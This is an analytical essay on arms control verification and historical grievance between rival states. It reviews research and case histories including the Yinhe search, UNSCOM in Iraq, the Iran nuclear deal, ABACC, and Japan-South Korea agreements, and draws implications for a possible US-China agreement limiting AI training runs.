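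The effect of a leadership change depends on how the states saw each other before. States that expected cooperation may have relied on informal understandings, since monitoring has drawbacks. When the change makes them less sure of each other, they hedge by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring. States that expected deception would have signed nothing. When they become less certain of it, an agreement becomes worth the risk, but only with intensive verification.

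On 10 September 1987, President Reagan and his advisers met in Miami to discuss how much verification to demand in the INF Treaty. The advisers disagreed over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers, meanwhile, were trying to work out what Reagan's political troubles meant for American policy. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty three months later.

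Statistical evidence supports the same conclusion. Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, which shares the book's title, used agreements from 1816 to 2007 and found that both leadership changes and unrest made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other factors. Another possible explanation for the effect of leadership changes is that new leaders want different things. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the arms race, and this may have mattered more than American doubts about his intentions.

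If Vaynman is right, a grievance could do the most damage by making beliefs about a rival harder to change. Suppose American officials think there is a 10 percent chance that China would keep an AI agreement, and then a new Chinese leader takes over. If they see a 30 percent chance that the new leader has changed course, and a 50 percent chance that China would keep the agreement in that case, their overall estimate rises to 22 percent. If they blame China's past conduct more on the country than on its leaders, they might see only a 5 percent chance of a change in course, and their estimate would rise only to 12 percent.

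Changes of government can help two countries sign a treaty, but they can also end it or make it harder to keep. The United States holds a presidential election every four years, while Xi Jinping has led China since 2012. In the near future, Chinese leaders will probably have occasion to reconsider their view of Washington more often than American leaders reconsider theirs of Beijing.

### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

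Almost any technology with a military use also has a civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two differences between such technologies affect the chances of arms control. One is how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. If the two uses look alike, inspectors need closer access. The other difference is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it widely, inspectors who check one site may learn secrets about many other things.

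They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed over time, which gave 29 cases.

| Military and civilian uses | How widespread | Cases | Examples | Record of agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Agreements, with few difficulties over information |
| Hard to tell apart | Few uses | 6 | Nuclear material, chemical technology | Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections |
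| Easy to tell apart | Many uses | 16 | Warships, tanks, combat aircraft | Many agreements, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, space technology since 1970 | Almost none |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last row the "dead zone". Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Moscow wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, and Washington could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. The only agreement in this zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system.

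Vaynman and Volpe also question Coe and Vaynman's account of SALT I. American satellites could already see the main Soviet launch sites in 1962, but Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and facilities. By 1971 the Soviet Union was launching larger rockets into space and keeping its missiles in silos, so American analysts could tell the two apart. Better satellites probably helped, but on Vaynman and Volpe's account they would not have been enough.

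Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones unless inspectors can examine their inner workings, and they think states will refuse that access because the same technology will run through much of their armed forces and economies. They recommend agreements on how states behave instead of on what they possess, such as the commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that under such agreements states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done, which would be unacceptable if the damage were catastrophic.

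This pessimistic conclusion concerns controls on military AI, and an AI safety agreement might avoid part of the problem. If it banned all training runs above a certain size, inspectors would not have to tell military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the 1920s, when the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. That would have been easier to verify but would have sacrificed the vehicles' economic value. A cap on training would likewise deprive AI companies of some of their most profitable products. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, which therefore provide no direct evidence on whether states can agree to control AI chips.

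A cap that applied to everyone would still leave the problem of widespread use, since one data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and military programmes. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, places large training clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. They are big industrial sites that use a lot of power, but records of chip activity could show how quickly a country can expand its computing and where the bottlenecks are. He also warns that AI will help analysts extract more secrets from the same records. The inspected state may then offer less data, and the other side may ask for more access to compensate.

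### How agreements end

Barbara Koremenos (2001) studied why states put end dates in agreements. Governments that can't foresee how the benefits will be divided may refuse a permanent deal but accept a temporary one, because they can see how it works and then renegotiate. Her main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members adopted for 25 years and extended indefinitely in 1995.

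Other treaties have no end date but let members leave. The INF Treaty allowed either party to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew. The Trump administration also objected that China was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, alleging Russian violations, and Russia followed in 2021.

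New START, which capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011 for ten years. It allowed one extension of up to five years, and the two governments extended it for the full five in 2021. On-site inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

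A president who dislikes a treaty can let it expire without the justification that withdrawing from a permanent treaty would require. Even governments that want a successor treaty may not bring it into force in time. The first START treaty expired in December 2009, and its replacement took effect 14 months later. A compute threshold needs frequent revision, which favours a short term for an AI agreement, but a 14-month gap would be long enough to train several generations of models.

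Strong verification has not kept treaties in force. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars et al., 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification, using factors such as the number of mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. The scores came from a two-day research event and depend on the weights chosen.

| Agreement | Verification score | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
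| START I | 58.69 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 56.84 | Expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 | United States withdrew in 2018 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 | United States left in 2020, Russia in 2021 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | In force |

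Verification probably didn't shorten the lives of the treaties at the top of the table. Those treaties limited weapons that governments badly wanted or feared, while few governments wanted to put nuclear weapons on the seabed. A treaty can also stay in force while a member violates it, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention that banned it.

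Wan and colleagues found that agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but that political conditions better explained the exceptions. The United States and the Soviet Union could demand rigorous verification from each other because they had similar incentives and capabilities. The United States and China may be close enough in AI for a similar bargain, although the country that is behind might prefer to wait until it catches up.

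The immediate causes of these endings were recent accusations, the war in Ukraine and the growing power of a country outside the treaty. Russian resentment over NATO's expansion may have contributed to the war, and so indirectly to the end of New START, but none of these studies tests whether it did.

### Whether past cheating prevents new agreements

Dodge argues that authoritarian states break arms control agreements when it suits them, and that democracies are slow to respond. Governments that have promoted a treaty don't want to admit that it is failing. In 1985, two years after the discovery of a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, the Reagan administration declared that it violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989, which Dodge attributes more to political change inside the Soviet Union than to American pressure. In the INF Treaty dispute, Washington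 met with Russia for at least a year before making its accusation public, and took two more years to convene the commission that handled such disputes.

Egel and Vaynman draw a very different conclusion from some of the same events. Besides building the radar, the Soviet Union developed a missile that violated SALT II and encrypted test data it was supposed to share. Yet the two governments began negotiating START I, and signed the INF Treaty, before they dealt with these violations in 1989. The United States also extended New START in 2021, two years after leaving the INF Treaty over Russian cheating. A treaty can still be useful when one side violates part of it. American officials used information from Open Skies flights to respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014, despite concerns about Russian compliance since at least 2010.

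The two accounts disagree more about whether new agreements were wise than about what happened. Dodge complains that Washington keeps signing agreements with governments that have cheated. So both accounts suggest that past violations don't usually prevent new agreements, at least between Washington and Moscow. Dodge's cases are mostly failures, which makes it hard to judge how often agreements work. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, which lasted more than 30 years.

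Dodge makes a stronger case about how to respond to cheating. She recommends that Congress require the government to set out its response to violations in advance, and Daley makes a similar proposal for AI. This would be more urgent for AI because a developer could finish a banned training run and copy the model within months, whereas the United States spent five years trying to bring Russia back into compliance with the INF Treaty. Advance planning would be especially useful between countries with a grievance, because accusations and punishments devised during a crisis are more likely to look like hostility.

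### What the data leave out

None of these datasets measures historical grievance. Coe and Vaynman examine what officials thought about detection and secrecy, Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies, and Wan and colleagues score the texts of agreements. Vaynman comes closest by including past military disputes between states and how similarly they vote at the United Nations, but the index of her book has no entry for grievance, memory or trust. Military disputes are a poor measure of grievance, since two countries can fight and then reconcile, or resent each other for a century without fighting again.

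The omission doesn't prove that grievance has no effect. A country that resents its rival may vote against it more often, so controlling for voting could hide some of the grievance's influence, as controlling for generalised trust may have done in Li and colleagues' survey. Grievance may also have made France more insistent on inspecting Germany in the 1920s, although fear of a larger neighbour that had recently invaded is enough to explain its insistence.

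Grievance is probably not usually decisive. Besides the INF Treaty, Vaynman's main case studies are agreements between Egypt and Israel, India and Pakistan, and the United States and Iran, all pairs with serious grievances. Britain and the United States, by contrast, refused inspections mainly to protect their secrets.

If power, interests and secrecy explain most of the record, reconciliation alone would not produce an AI agreement, and negotiators should first work on reducing what inspectors can learn. Grievance would matter most when other conditions barely favoured a deal. Suppose, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, that a state's rival must be able to detect at least 50 percent of attempts to cheat, and that the state can safely allow 60 percent. A grievance that made the rival demand 70 percent would prevent the deal. If the state could safely allow 90 percent, the same grievance would only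 make the inspections more intrusive.

Researchers could test whether grievance hinders arms control by rating pairs of rivals on signs of it, such as unmet demands for an apology or hostile accounts in school textbooks. They could then compare pairs with similar power, technology and secrecy to see whether those with a grievance signed fewer agreements or demanded more inspections. With only about 225 agreements in three centuries, many involving the same few countries, the study would probably detect only a large effect.

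## Case histories of inspections and agreements between states with a grievance

The datasets on arms control leave grievance out, but in individual cases we can trace what each side remembered and how that affected what it signed or let inspectors see. Inspections added to the grievance in three of the cases below: the search of a Chinese ship in 1993, the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq, and the monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme. In three others, an arrangement survived hostility, at least in part. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants, India and Pakistan exchange lists of theirs every year, and Japan and South Korea still share military intelligence, although their agreement on wartime sexual slavery broke down. The main difficulty throughout is separating the effects of grievance from those of ordinary interests.

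### The search of the Yinhe

In July 1993, American intelligence agencies were very confident that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was carrying ingredients for mustard gas and nerve gas to Iran. In the Los Angeles Times' *Chemicals on Chinese Ship Usable for Arms, U.S. Says* (1993), an unnamed intelligence official put the cargo at "tens of tons". The Independent's *US cargo threat* quoted Secretary of State Warren Christopher as having "reliable information" about it. Washington was already suspicious because it believed China had recently sold missile parts to Pakistan and weapons to Iran. China's grievance was older and broader. Its schools had just begun to put more emphasis on the century of humiliation, and a foreign navy was following a Chinese merchant ship.

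In van Heijst's *Spy vs Spy* (2018), John Tkacik, then chief of China analysis in the State Department's intelligence bureau, recalls that the CIA expected China to get rid of the evidence if it learned of the accusation. Washington therefore began with a general question about Chinese export law and named the ship only after it had left Chinese ports. By then, China could no longer do the simplest check, which was to open the container at home. Di Hua, a Chinese arms control scholar at Stanford, later argued that the chemicals had been on the ship's original manifest but that Chinese customs had stopped them. If he was right, the Americans were relying on a manifest that had been accurate but was out of date, and a private inquiry might have settled the matter in days.

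China investigated and denied the accusation. American warships and aircraft followed the Yinhe, which spent more than three weeks at anchor and ran short of water and fuel. In late August the two governments agreed that Saudi officials would direct a search at the port of Dammam. By Tkacik's account, about 23 CIA staff attended. They went straight to the container they suspected and found toys and ballpoint pens. The inspectors then checked the rest of the roughly 600 containers and found neither chemical.

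The State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages.

The search cleared an innocent party, which is one of the purposes of verification, but it produced little trust. Some American officials still believed that the chemicals had been aboard and that the crew had dumped them or put them ashore. In an invented example, an official is 95 percent sure of the accusation before the search and thinks a guilty crew would have a 30 percent chance of getting rid of the cargo unseen. When the search finds no chemicals, that official's estimate should fall only to about 85 percent. Someone who started at 50 percent, with the same view of the crew's chances, should fall to 23 percent. An inspection that finds nothing is therefore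 less convincing to people who were already strongly suspicious.

China used the mistake to cast doubt on other American accusations. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported that Chinese officials deliberately described the Yinhe claims in the same language as the American charge about missile parts for Pakistan, to suggest that both were false. Tkacik called the affair a "propaganda coup" after which China dismissed American intelligence on other matters. Chinese media later called it an unforgettable humiliation and cited it as a reason for building BeiDou, China's alternative to GPS, because in the Chinese account the United States had cut off the ship's satellite navigation.

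The two sides also remember the search differently. Chinese accounts say American pressure kept the ship out of Gulf ports, but the Los Angeles Times reported at the time that American diplomats spent days persuading Gulf governments to let it dock. Tkacik recalled in a 2001 interview that China refused any inspection until the ship's master grew anxious. But *Chinese Ship Stopped by U.S* (Associated Press, August 1993) reported that a Chinese assistant foreign minister had already suggested a joint inspection at the first unloading port. The 1993 report is probably more reliable, and if so, a well-informed American official had forgotten the Chinese offer within eight years.

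The humiliation didn't stop China from later accepting much more regular inspection. In 1997, four years after the incident, it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened its chemical industry to international inspectors under rules that applied to every member. President Jiang Zemin had pursued better relations with Washington despite criticism from hardliners. Beijing also had reasons besides grievance to publicise the affair, including American sanctions over the missile parts and its bid for the 2000 Olympics.

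A false alarm about AI could easily take the same form, with one government accusing another of a secret training run based on intelligence it will not share. It would be harder to clear up, because inspectors could open every container on the Yinhe, but a data centre that finished a banned training run last month may look just like one that never started. If the accuser also waited for fear that the evidence would disappear, the records that could have cleared the accused might be gone.

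### The United Nations in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find them and oversee their destruction, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled Iraq's nuclear programme. Governments lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors. All the obligations fell on Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait and lost the war.

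Foreign distrust of Iraq was reasonable. Inspectors destroyed tens of thousands of chemical munitions, but Iraq concealed most of its biological programme for years. Much of the concealment came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 after a family dispute.

Iraq also had reason for distrust. It is one of the main cases for Coe and Vaynman, whose model of arms control includes a limit on how much monitoring a state can safely allow. While UNSCOM was working, the United States was secretly helping Saddam's domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In March 1999, Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American operatives had also hidden eavesdropping equipment, without UNSCOM's knowledge, in the system that carried pictures from the UN's monitoring cameras.

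Some of the places and people that inspectors needed to examine in Iraq also protected Saddam. The Special Security Office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors needed to question its staff, but it also guarded Saddam. His palaces were large enough to conceal a laboratory, and a tour of them would have revealed how his guards protected him. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. On captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

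Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some analysts suggested that Iraq was protecting its leader. Iraq had in fact suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. To illustrate the mistake, suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that Iraq is hiding weapons, and that Iraq would obstruct inspectors 90 percent of the time if it were. If an Iraq without hidden weapons would obstruct them only 10 percent of the time, an obstructed visit raises the estimate to 90 percent. If fear of a coup would lead it to obstruct them 80 percent of the time, the estimate rises only to 53 percent. Washington's covert campaign made the second assumption more realistic, but few of the people who judged Iraq's behaviour seem to have considered the campaign.

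In December 1998 the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included the security services that protected Saddam. UNSCOM never returned, and in 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees rather than officials on loan from governments. The new inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002 and had found no revived weapons programme by the time the United States invaded in March 2003.

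Coe and Vaynman seem to go too far in arguing that if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse them and the war would not have happened. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official policy. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state complies because its rival rewards it, and Iraq could expect little reward. Saddam also planned to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Even without the spying, then, the two governments probably had incompatible aims.

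Espionage still did lasting damage, because it meant that Iraq had been at least partly right to suspect the inspectors. The overlap between weapons sites and Saddam's guards has a close parallel in AI, where one data centre may run commercial models and also process data for an intelligence agency. The host government's belief that inspectors might spy there would be enough to cause trouble, even if none did. Any monitoring device a rival had built or installed would invite the same suspicion that Gellman's report confirmed about the cameras.

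### Iran, from the nuclear deal to the bombing

Many Iranians remember 1953, when the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow their prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. Americans remember 1979, when Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran and held 52 Americans hostage for 444 days. Iran had also built uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in secret. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or, with more work, bomb material.

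Despite all this, Iran signed a deal in 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. It agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67 percent for 15 years and to cut its stockpile of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. In return, the others lifted many of their sanctions. IAEA inspectors had regular access to the enrichment plants and monitored the workshops that made centrifuges. If they wanted to visit an undeclared site and Iran objected, a set procedure would settle the dispute within 24 days.

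Inspections under the Iran nuclear deal worked. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, apart from twice holding slightly too much heavy water. President Trump still withdrew in May 2018, objecting that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Every Republican senator had opposed the deal in 2015. Memories of the hostage crisis may have made the deal easier to attack, but party loyalty and disputes with Iran at the time seem enough to explain the withdrawal.

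Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then exceeded them step by step. In 2021 it started enriching to 60 percent and reduced the IAEA's access. American hawks could point to a real breach, while Iranian hawks could say that their country had been punished for complying. The survey evidence on broken trade promises suggests that such a record damages public trust. After 2018, it would have been very hard to persuade Iranians to trust another agreement signed by the United States.

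On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran was failing to meet its inspection obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next morning, and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites on 22 June. Within days, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Iranian politicians accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, rejected the accusation.

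Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, shortly before the war. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began and had to cancel. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. An Iranian official could conclude that declaring a site gives an enemy a target. Western intelligence agencies knew about Natanz and Fordow before Iran declared them, which weakens that argument. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, the fear that a rival will use what it learns to attack limits how much monitoring is possible, and bombing an inspected country's declared plants can only strengthen that fear.

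The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The war that followed included strikes on nuclear sites, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June, Washington and Tehran reached an initial agreement to end the war. The Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that Iran would at a minimum have to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. More fighting soon followed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026).

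By November 2026, the Bushehr power station was the only site in Iran the IAEA had inspected since the bombing of June 2025. The agency's figure for Iran's stockpile of 60 percent uranium was still 440.9 kilograms, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they had not done so for 17 months.

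Each side has a coherent case for blaming the other. At the IAEA's November board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). They said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was publicly threatening more attacks. Its ambassador said that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential.

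Refusing inspectors also has practical uses for Iran. Nobody outside the country knows where the uranium is, which makes it harder to bomb and more valuable in a negotiation. A government that wanted a weapon and one that only feared another attack would both refuse inspectors, so outsiders can't tell which kind Iran has. The prospects for a settlement looked poor at the end of the year. In November a senior Iranian security official repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, and members of parliament debated leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). In December the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reported on growing American scepticism.

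The years from 2015 to 2018 are probably more instructive for AI agreements than the war. Iran accepted intrusive monitoring despite memories of the 1953 coup, and the monitoring gave accurate results. The deal ended because a new government in the United States, which was not under inspection, withdrew from it. Good verification of data centres in China or the United States would not stop the other country's leader from abandoning an AI agreement they disliked.

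### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil had competed for influence in South America since the 1820s, when they fought over what is now Uruguay. In the 1970s they quarrelled over Itaipu, a huge dam that Brazil was building with Paraguay upstream of Argentina. Both had military governments and built enrichment plants in secret. They also refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair because it allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else.

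Argentina and Brazil moved closer in small steps. In 1979 they settled the dispute over the dam, and in 1980 they signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. In 1983, before Argentina announced its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, its president wrote to Brazil's president about it. In 1987 President Raúl Alfonsín took Brazil's president, José Sarney, to see the plant, and the next year Sarney invited Alfonsín to a Brazilian one. The visits fit Kydd's account of reassurance quite well. They exposed a real secret, which a government planning to build a bomb would have been less willing to do, but they didn't put either country in serious danger.

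In 1991 Argentina and Brazil created a joint nuclear inspection agency, ABACC. Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones, and the agency divides its senior posts equally between the two countries. The IAEA also inspects the plants, under an agreement it signed with both countries and ABACC the same year. The system has survived economic collapse in Argentina and open hostility between the countries' presidents, including Javier Milei and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

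Brazil placed screens around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect their design. ABACC, the joint Brazilian-Argentine inspectorate, accepted the screens, but in 2004 the IAEA asked to see more. After months of argument, Brazil and the IAEA agreed that the centrifuges would stay hidden, but inspectors could see more of the surrounding equipment and measure the uranium going in and coming out. An AI inspector might similarly balance transparency and security by measuring how much computation a data centre performs without seeing the model.

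The grievance between Argentina and Brazil was mild. They had not fought each other since 1852, and historians who interviewed the officials involved mostly describe a competition for prestige, with little fear of attack. Both countries returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, and the new presidents wanted more control over their armed forces. Both economies were in crisis and needed foreign technology that was hard to obtain without inspections. Their strongest resentment may have been a shared one, of the nuclear powers. Officials who distrusted the IAEA as an instrument of those powers found it easier to accept inspectors from the neighboring country.

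ABACC is good evidence that rivals can inspect each other directly and on equal terms for decades, but much weaker evidence that they can do so when they have a serious grievance or badly want to win their competition. Neither Argentina nor Brazil was close to gaining a decisive advantage from nuclear weapons, whereas many American and Chinese officials think AI could provide one.

### India and Pakistan

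India and Pakistan reached a nuclear agreement despite deep grievances. The partition of British India in 1947 killed at least several hundred thousand people, and the two countries have since fought several wars, mostly over Kashmir. In the mid-1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. In December 1988 they signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Every 1 January since 1992, each has given the other a list of its facilities and their locations.

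This agreement does not provide for inspections. The lists are secret, and analysts reported in the 1990s that each country's first list had left out an enrichment plant. A government can compare the list it receives with its own intelligence but has no right to visit a site or demand a correction.

India and Pakistan have continued their yearly exchange of lists of nuclear installations through every crisis so far. They exchanged lists in January 2002, when their armies faced each other across the border after an attack on India's parliament, and in January 2009, weeks after gunmen from Pakistan killed more than 160 people in Mumbai. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and in May the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. They exchanged lists again on 1 January 2026,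 for the 35th year in a row.

The ban on attacks seems to have held as well. During the fighting in May, rumours spread that India had struck a nuclear weapons store in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. The Indian air force denied it, and the IAEA said it had detected no release of radiation. The fighting did not test the ban severely, since neither side had much to gain from bombing the other's reactors and both would have risked fallout and nuclear escalation.

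India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty the day after the Pahalgam attack, though it has kept exchanging lists of reactors with Pakistan. The treaty divides the rivers that both countries depend on, and it had survived every war between them since 1960. Pakistan needs the water, so suspending the treaty punishes it, whereas withholding a list of reactors would punish nobody and would make both sides slightly less safe. The exchange has probably lasted because it requires little of either side and neither can use it to hurt the other. Governments that resent each other can keep up an exchange like this for decades, but that doesn't show whether they could keep an agreement that limits something they value.

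The counterpart for AI would be an exchange of lists of large data centres, or notices of large training runs. It could survive a crisis over Taiwan if neither side could hurt the other by stopping it. But the lists would have to contain little that a rival's satellites couldn't already find, because a government that has watched the bombing of Iran will be wary of telling an adversary where its most important data centres are.

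### Two agreements between Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea are both allies of the United States, and neither fits Kydd's hostile player well. Their dispute therefore helps separate grievance from fear of attack. It also comes close to an experiment, because one South Korean president signed two agreements with Japan within a year, and the same successor inherited both.

The first dealt with the grievance itself. Before and during the Second World War, Japan's military held large numbers of women and girls, many of them Korean, in brothels for its soldiers. They are known by the euphemism "comfort women". In December 2015 the South Korean government of President Park Geun-hye agreed to treat the issue as finally and irreversibly resolved. In return, Japan apologised again and promised one billion yen, then worth about $8 million, for a foundation to support the survivors. South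 Korea also said it would try to address Japan's concerns about a statue outside the Japanese embassy in Seoul that commemorates the women.

About 70 percent of the survivors who were alive at the time accepted payments. But the South Korean government had not properly consulted them before it signed, and several prominent survivors rejected the deal. Protesters put up another statue outside the Japanese consulate in Busan in December 2016, and Japan recalled its ambassador. Moon Jae-in, who became president in 2017 after Park's impeachment, set up a review, which concluded that the negotiators had not given enough weight to the victims' views and had kept parts of the deal secret. He did not formally cancel the agreement, but in 2018 his government announced that it would close the foundation. Many Japanese politicians concluded that South Korea would reopen any settlement whenever its government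 changed.

The other agreement, which Park's government signed in November 2016, lets the two countries share military secrets directly, mainly about North Korea's missiles. Seoul had called off an earlier signing in 2012, less than an hour before the ceremony, because of public anger. Most of the public was still opposed in 2016, and Park was about to face impeachment. If an agreement needs domestic legitimacy to last, this one should have been the more fragile of the two, because Japan was unpopular and Park was discredited.

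The intelligence agreement between South Korea and Japan nearly collapsed in 2019. In October 2018 South Korea's supreme court had ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans it had used as forced labour during the war. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of three chemicals that South Korean companies needed to make computer chips. Tokyo cited security concerns, but most South Koreans saw the controls as retaliation for the ruling. In August Seoul announced it would let the intelligence agreement lapse, then reversed the decision in November, hours before the agreement would have expired. President Yoon Suk Yeol fully restored it in 2023. Lee Jae-myung, who took office in 2025 and comes from the same party as Moon Jae-in, the president during the dispute, has said it would be undesirable to overturn earlier governments' agreements with Japan.

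North Korea's missiles and heavy lobbying of Seoul by the United States, which wanted its allies to share intelligence, probably explain most of this reversal. The terms may also have helped, since both countries gave and received information and neither had to declare a painful subject closed. The agreement renews automatically each year unless one side gives 90 days' notice, which gave Moon time to change his mind.

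The episode also shows how a past grievance can lead to a present one. A dispute about wartime labour led to a court ruling, which probably led to export controls, which almost ended an agreement about missiles. Export controls on chip technology are already central to the quarrel between the United States and China, and could directly threaten an AI agreement. The two countries also have no stronger common ally that could press them both to stay in.

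### Who inspected, and on what terms

The cases contain seven arrangements, because Japan and South Korea had two.

| Arrangement | Who checked | Equal obligations | Grievance was the subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the Yinhe | Saudi officials, with American experts | No | No | Nothing found, resentment grew |
| UNSCOM in Iraq | Inspectors on loan from governments | No | No | Ended in 1998 |
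| Iran nuclear deal | The IAEA | No | No | United States left in 2018 |
| ABACC | Each other's nationals, and the IAEA | Yes | No | Still working |
| India-Pakistan lists | Nobody | Yes | No | Still working |
| "Comfort women" agreement | Nobody | No | Yes | Foundation closed |
| Japan-South Korea intelligence agreement | Nobody | Yes | No | Still working |

Among the seven arrangements, the three that succeeded had equal obligations and the four that failed did not. If equality had nothing to do with success, a match this exact would occur by chance only once in 35 times. But the seven are not a random sample. They were chosen because they are well known, and the failures are well known partly because they were so unequal. Cases outside the list do not fit the pattern. The INF Treaty and New START both had equal inspections and still ended. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept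 inspections that the nuclear powers are not obliged to accept, and the treaty has lasted for more than fifty years.

Unequal terms may also be a symptom of the conditions that cause resentment. A victor can impose inspections on a defeated country, and a strong state can demand them of a weak one, so unequal terms are most common where resentment would be high anyway. An American-Chinese agreement would almost certainly have equal terms on paper, since neither country could impose unequal ones on the other, but the effects might still be unequal. A cap on training runs would take away the leading country's advantage, and inspections would expose more in whichever country runs its military and commercial work in the same buildings.

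Who the inspectors are seems to matter less than what the inspecting side's government is doing at the same time. The IAEA is an international body, but it still lost access to Iran after two of its member states bombed the sites it inspected. Argentina and Brazil let each other's inspectors into their most sensitive plants, and this worked because neither government was trying to attack or overthrow the other. China accepted Saudi Arabia, an American security partner, as host of the 1993 search. A neutral AI inspectorate would help, but not enough if a government used its findings to plan sabotage.

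The evidence on agreements that try to settle the grievance itself comes mainly from one failure, the 2015 agreement. That failure is informative because so much else was the same in the intelligence agreement. Other attempts have done better. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China during the war, and the work has continued for years, though far behind schedule. Both governments can measure progress in clearing the shells. The 2015 agreement instead asked South Koreans to regard a moral question as closed, which their government could promise but had no way to ensure.

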